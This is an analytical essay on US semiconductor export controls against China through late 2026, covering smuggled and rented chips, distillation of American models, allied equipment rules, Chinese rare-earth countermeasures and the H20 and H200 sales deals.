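DeepSeek's later models have not settled the argument. The company still named compute as a constraint at the end of 2025, but AI Central reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR now supports running DeepSeek's V4 model. Running a finished model is easier for a weaker chip than training one, so this is good evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia for some work, but it does little to show that Huawei can do so for all of it.

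### Smuggled and rented chips

Huawei's chips provide only part of the compute available to Chinese developers. They also have older Nvidia chips, the H20s and H200s that Washington has at times allowed Nvidia to sell, and whatever they can smuggle or rent. Some of Huawei's own chips also use foreign-made dies. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

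SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a second-hand summary. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so that would be enough for about a million of them. This is more than Epoch's estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output, although the smuggled chips presumably arrived over several years.

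The true number is unknown, and McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators failed to establish it at a hearing on 3 December 2026. They asked repeatedly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips with Alibaba as its main committed customer. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. The rules allowed a Chinese company like Alibaba to rent chips in South-East Asia and use them over the internet, but moving them to China would have been smuggling. The original sales records would look the same in both cases.

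The United States restricted rental on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. It also notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Under Biden, the Treasury was among the departments that wanted narrower controls.

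Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides compute above a set limit to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The limit is a combined processing score of 12 million, and data centres that operate as one network count together. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations there.

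An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so 760 H800s could complete the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's final run in about five months. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips in one place to repeat DeepSeek's 2024 result, but not enough to train a current frontier model in a reasonable time. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, which suggests that Chinese companies were renting on a large scale.

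Rhodium Group tries to include all these sources in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, which models the total compute available to Chinese firms and compares it with the compute installed in the United States. In the model, strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, combined with ending H200 licences, would widen the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If American compute is the same in both cases, those routes would supply about half of what Chinese firms have. Although these figures are modelled rather than measured, they show that judging the controls by Huawei's output alone would be misleading.

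### Learning from American models

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. A developer sends many questions to an American model and trains its own model on the answers. This takes less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

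If distillation explains much of China's progress, a small gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence that the chip controls failed, because Chinese companies could be badly short of compute and still stay close by copying. Taking the lead would be harder, since they would have no stronger model to learn from. Several people in Shanghai told Webster that they expected American models to run into new dangers first because those models were further ahead. Such a lead would be consistent with Chinese companies copying American models, but also with their doing efficient research on fewer chips.

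### The missing comparison

Isolating the effect of the October 2022 controls would require comparing Chinese AI today with what it would have been without them. Chinese AI before the controls is a poor substitute for that comparison, because ChatGPT appeared a month after they began and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. The US had also acted against Huawei from 2019, and the first Trump administration had persuaded the Netherlands to restrict exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Some of Huawei's present weakness comes from those earlier measures. Nvidia has lost market share partly because Beijing has refused to let in chips such as the H20.

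A more modest study could estimate how many chips the controls kept out of China, and then how much better Chinese models would have been with them. The first estimate would require a reliable count of smuggled and rented chips, which even the Senate could not get. The second would require developers' internal records showing which experiments they cancelled or shrank for lack of compute, and how much they relied on American models' outputs. DeepSeek and its competitors have commercial reasons to keep these records private.

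The November rule may allow a narrower test of how much renting chips abroad has mattered. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and some Chinese developers depend on rented chips abroad much more than others. If rental has mattered as much as Rhodium's model implies, those developers should fall behind competitors with chips at home, unless they replace the rented chips they lose with smuggled ones.

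## Retaliation, allies and bargaining over chips

The officials who designed the October 2022 controls expected China to retaliate. In his WIRED article, Webster lists the risks they weighed. Beijing might act against American companies that depend on China, such as Apple, or cut off critical minerals. Relations would suffer, and foreign suppliers might remove American technology from their products to avoid American rules. Webster attributes these fears to officials and does not present them as his own forecasts. The Wire China adds that officials also expected that they would have to force allies to comply and that companies such as Nvidia would lose some sales.

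Webster has published few warnings of his own. The clearest is from May 2019, when he predicted that the Huawei ban would push Chinese firms towards suppliers beyond American reach. He is not known to have published any forecast that Beijing would restrict minerals. In August 2025 he told Hendrix that people in China's AI companies know that US semiconductor policy "has been designed to hold back China's progress".

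### Japan and the Netherlands

Washington needed allies mainly for the controls on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon make the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers. According to Webster, limits by the United States alone would have failed because Chinese factories could have bought from these companies instead, costing American firms sales while doing little harm to China.

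The United States imposed its controls before finishing talks with Japan and the Netherlands because it wanted to act before the H100 reached China. The ban on AI chips could work without the two allies, since American companies designed the chips, but the equipment controls were incomplete until both countries joined.

The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023. They did not publish its text, and each ally wrote its own rules. Japan's rules covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch rules followed in September. Chinese factories could therefore keep buying some kinds of machines from Japan and the Netherlands for nine to eleven months after American firms had to stop selling them.

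Washington soon wanted more than the allies had agreed to. Rhodium Group's *All In* explains that in October 2023 BIS cut the permitted share of American content in certain lithography machines to zero, but exempted countries with equivalent controls. An ASML machine could now need an American licence because of a single American part, unless the Dutch government imposed its own controls on the machine. The Dutch did so in September 2024. Their decision kept the licensing in The Hague, so it is little evidence of whether they agreed with Washington about the danger. The argument in *Hard Then, Harder Now* implies that reluctant members are the ones likely to defect as the list of restricted goods grows.

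Evidence on the officials' fourth fear is thin. A toolmaker that removes American parts from its machines has little reason to announce it.

### China's countermeasures

Micron was the first American company Beijing targeted. On 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its equipment rules, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron's memory chips. In May it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. The regulator cited security risks and did not mention export controls, so the argument that this was retaliation depends on the timing.

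The same is true of the first mineral controls. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their equipment rules, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The commerce ministry said it was not targeting any country, but a former vice-minister, Wei Jianguo, told China Daily that countermeasures were only beginning. *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025), from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, describes these controls as "seemingly intended to deter" containment through US technology restrictions, which would make them as much a warning against future restrictions as a punishment for past ones. Licences for graphite followed that October, three days after BIS revised its chip rules. But graphite is mainly a battery material, and the European Union had just opened an inquiry into Chinese electric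 cars, so the chip rules were not the only possible cause.

Of China's mineral export restrictions, the December 2024 ban is the best documented as a response to the chip controls. The day after BIS issued its package of 2 December, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and its commerce ministry complained that Washington was abusing export controls.

China's rare-earth restrictions of 2025 began in a dispute over tariffs, not chips. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of them essential for strong magnets, and China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. Combs (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission, explained this as a response to Donald Trump's tariffs. China had matched the tariffs, but equal tariffs hurt it more because it sells more to the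 United States than it buys, and the mineral restrictions helped to make up the difference. The H20 ban cannot have been the cause, because the US government told Nvidia about it five days after the restrictions began. The restrictions were having an effect by May, when Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for lack of magnets.

The next round did involve export controls. The Entity List had covered only the organisations it named, so a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary with a different name. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together held 50 per cent or more. If one listed firm owned 30 per cent of a factory and another owned 20 per cent, the factory now needed a licence too.

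On 9 October Beijing responded with what Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* describes as countermeasures. It tightened controls on the whole rare-earth supply chain and on lithium battery materials, and put 14 foreign organisations on its Unreliable Entity List. One of them was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes Huawei's chips apart to find out who made them.

The two governments disagreed about what to call this. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar whose analysis appears in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, starts the sequence with the American subsidiaries rule of 29 September. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said China's move was "not proportional retaliation" but economic coercion. Analysts from the consultancy Trivium China, speaking on the Sinica Podcast, thought it was partly retaliation for the September rule and partly a long-planned step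 in building China's own system of export controls. Trivium's reading fits the dates better. Beijing published the measures ten days after the American rule, on the first working day after a week-long holiday, and officials could hardly have written controls for an entire supply chain in that time. The September rule probably affected the timing of the measures more than their content.

The United States and China now use their export controls as bargaining chips with each other, whatever first prompted each measure. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October 2025, each side suspended its newest measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 both extended the suspensions to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) covers the US rule on subsidiaries, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth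 controls until January* (2026) reports the Chinese extension. The same day, China also extended its suspension of the controls it had placed on 16 American organisations in April 2025. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) ties that decision to the "consensus" of the latest trade talks.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US rule on subsidiaries of listed firms | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
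| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| China's licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |

Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the licences still in force cover dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for both missiles and electric cars. The truce therefore left Beijing with its most useful controls.

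It also survived a serious test in mid-November, when BIS released its rule on rented chips just before Trump flew to Shenzhen to meet Xi. US officials were preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry instead extended the suspension of its gallium ban, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero attributes this to Beijing's view that divisions inside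 the administration led to the new curbs and that Trump is its best hope of stopping more.

### Whether the controls taught Beijing

Henry Farrell argued in Programmable Mutter after the October 2025 measures that China was "very deliberately copying the US". CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* draws a similar conclusion from four case studies between August 2020 and February 2025. It says Washington looked for China's chokepoints, often without fully anticipating retaliation, while Beijing built tools that mirror the American ones.

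The text of the Chinese rules supports this. Like the American 25 per cent test, the October 2025 rules would cover foreign products based on their content, but the threshold is only 0.1 per cent of the product's value in Chinese rare earths, or ten cents in a $100 device. They also cover subsidiaries at least half owned by restricted organisations. The strongest evidence is that they require special review for buyers who make logic chips of 14 nanometres or better, almost exactly the threshold BIS set in October 2022.

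China already knew, however, that its minerals gave it power before the US imposed chip controls. In 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, its shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. In 2020, after the Huawei listing but more than two years before the October 2022 controls, Xi called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. Chinese leaders would therefore probably have built some such leverage in any case. But they seem to have copied Washington's legal methods, which let them apply pressure openly, adjust it by licence and extend it to factories in other countries.

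Those who think the United States has more leverage accept that China has some. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod Rare Earth Export Controls*, an October 2025 discussion with Chris McGuire and the historian Chris Miller, includes the argument that the US has "escalation dominance", meaning that at each step it could do China more harm than it would suffer. For example, China could hardly shut out TSMC without hurting itself more. The gap in chip production, which McGuire also discusses in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, supports this argument, and Washington could still further restrict the supply of tools and parts to Chinese factories.

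Yet the United States suspended its subsidiaries rule within six weeks. One reason may be that the two kinds of pressure work at different speeds. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while a laboratory short of chips falls behind over years and can rent or smuggle some in the meantime. A government can have the stronger position over five years and still give way in a dispute that lasts a few months. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) describes the two countries as pressing on each other from opposite ends of the same supply chains, which also means that neither can easily escape the other's pressure.

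### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, because Chinese buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer or divert it to one. In July it reversed the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had put the H20 into the trade deal "with the magnets", and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called it a negotiating chip. China's commerce ministry did not accept that China had given anything in return, and said only that the United States had approved the sales on its own initiative.

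In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Webster calls the arrangement legally questionable. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law that authorises the chip controls forbids fees for licence applications, so the administration would have had to show that a payment in return for licences was neither an export tax nor an application fee. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reported disbelief among security, economic and legal experts.

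China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Lutnick had given Beijing another reason to reject it by saying on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, whose processing score equals the H100's and is nearly seven times the H20's. From January 2026 BIS judged applications one by one. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China and were subject to a 25 per cent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This route let the government collect its share as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

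Washington licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all of them had been H200s, they would have provided about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

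Few of these chips arrived. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. Beijing let in the first batches in August, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne.

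The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. That would be $4,000 a chip for 600,000 chips, a fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales at another time or the stockpile is smaller than reported. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but gave no reason.

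### Security and bargaining

A security control rests on the claim that the goods are too dangerous to sell to a particular buyer, and a 15 per cent payment does not make them safer. Former officials from Trump's first term made this objection in a letter to Lutnick, quoted in Phenomenal World (2025). They called the H20 reversal "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's military and economic edge in AI. A speaker at a CFR briefing compared the H200 decision with the Biden administration's aim of keeping the largest possible lead. The speaker considered the reversal very significant because developers need large numbers of such chips to build leading AI systems.

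The administration replied on security grounds that if Chinese companies keep buying American chips, they stay dependent on them and Huawei loses customers. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn had proposed a similar approach in 2020, before the Biden team chose denial instead. Brookings also made a commercial case for the H200 sales. But both arguments assume that China will buy the chips, and Beijing has rationed them to protect its own industry.

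Trading chips for rare earths is easier to defend. The US military needs magnets too, so a government might reasonably accept some risk from Chinese AI to keep its missile factories supplied. Judging such a bargain would require knowing how much compute Washington gave up and how long losing dysprosium would have delayed production. The officials who called the H20 a bargaining chip gave neither figure.

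Bargaining also changes what China expects. Stratfor's *How U.S. Export Concessions Could Boost China's AI Ambitions* (2025) predicted that putting trade first would embolden Beijing to ask for looser controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments, which restricted their own companies' sales at Washington's request, can fairly ask why Nvidia may pay a fee to sell China chips that their toolmakers may not help China make. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, wrote that the revenue deal redefined export control policy, since earlier administrations had justified the controls on national security grounds.

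Rhodium Group presents the decision as a choice between a transactional approach and robust enforcement, but thinks a middle path is more likely than either. The events of November 2026 seem to fit that middle path. Bessent had called the H20 a negotiating chip, yet the department he runs helped write the rule against renting chips abroad. In the same month, BIS kept its subsidiaries rule suspended for another two months, so a company on the Entity List can still buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not named.
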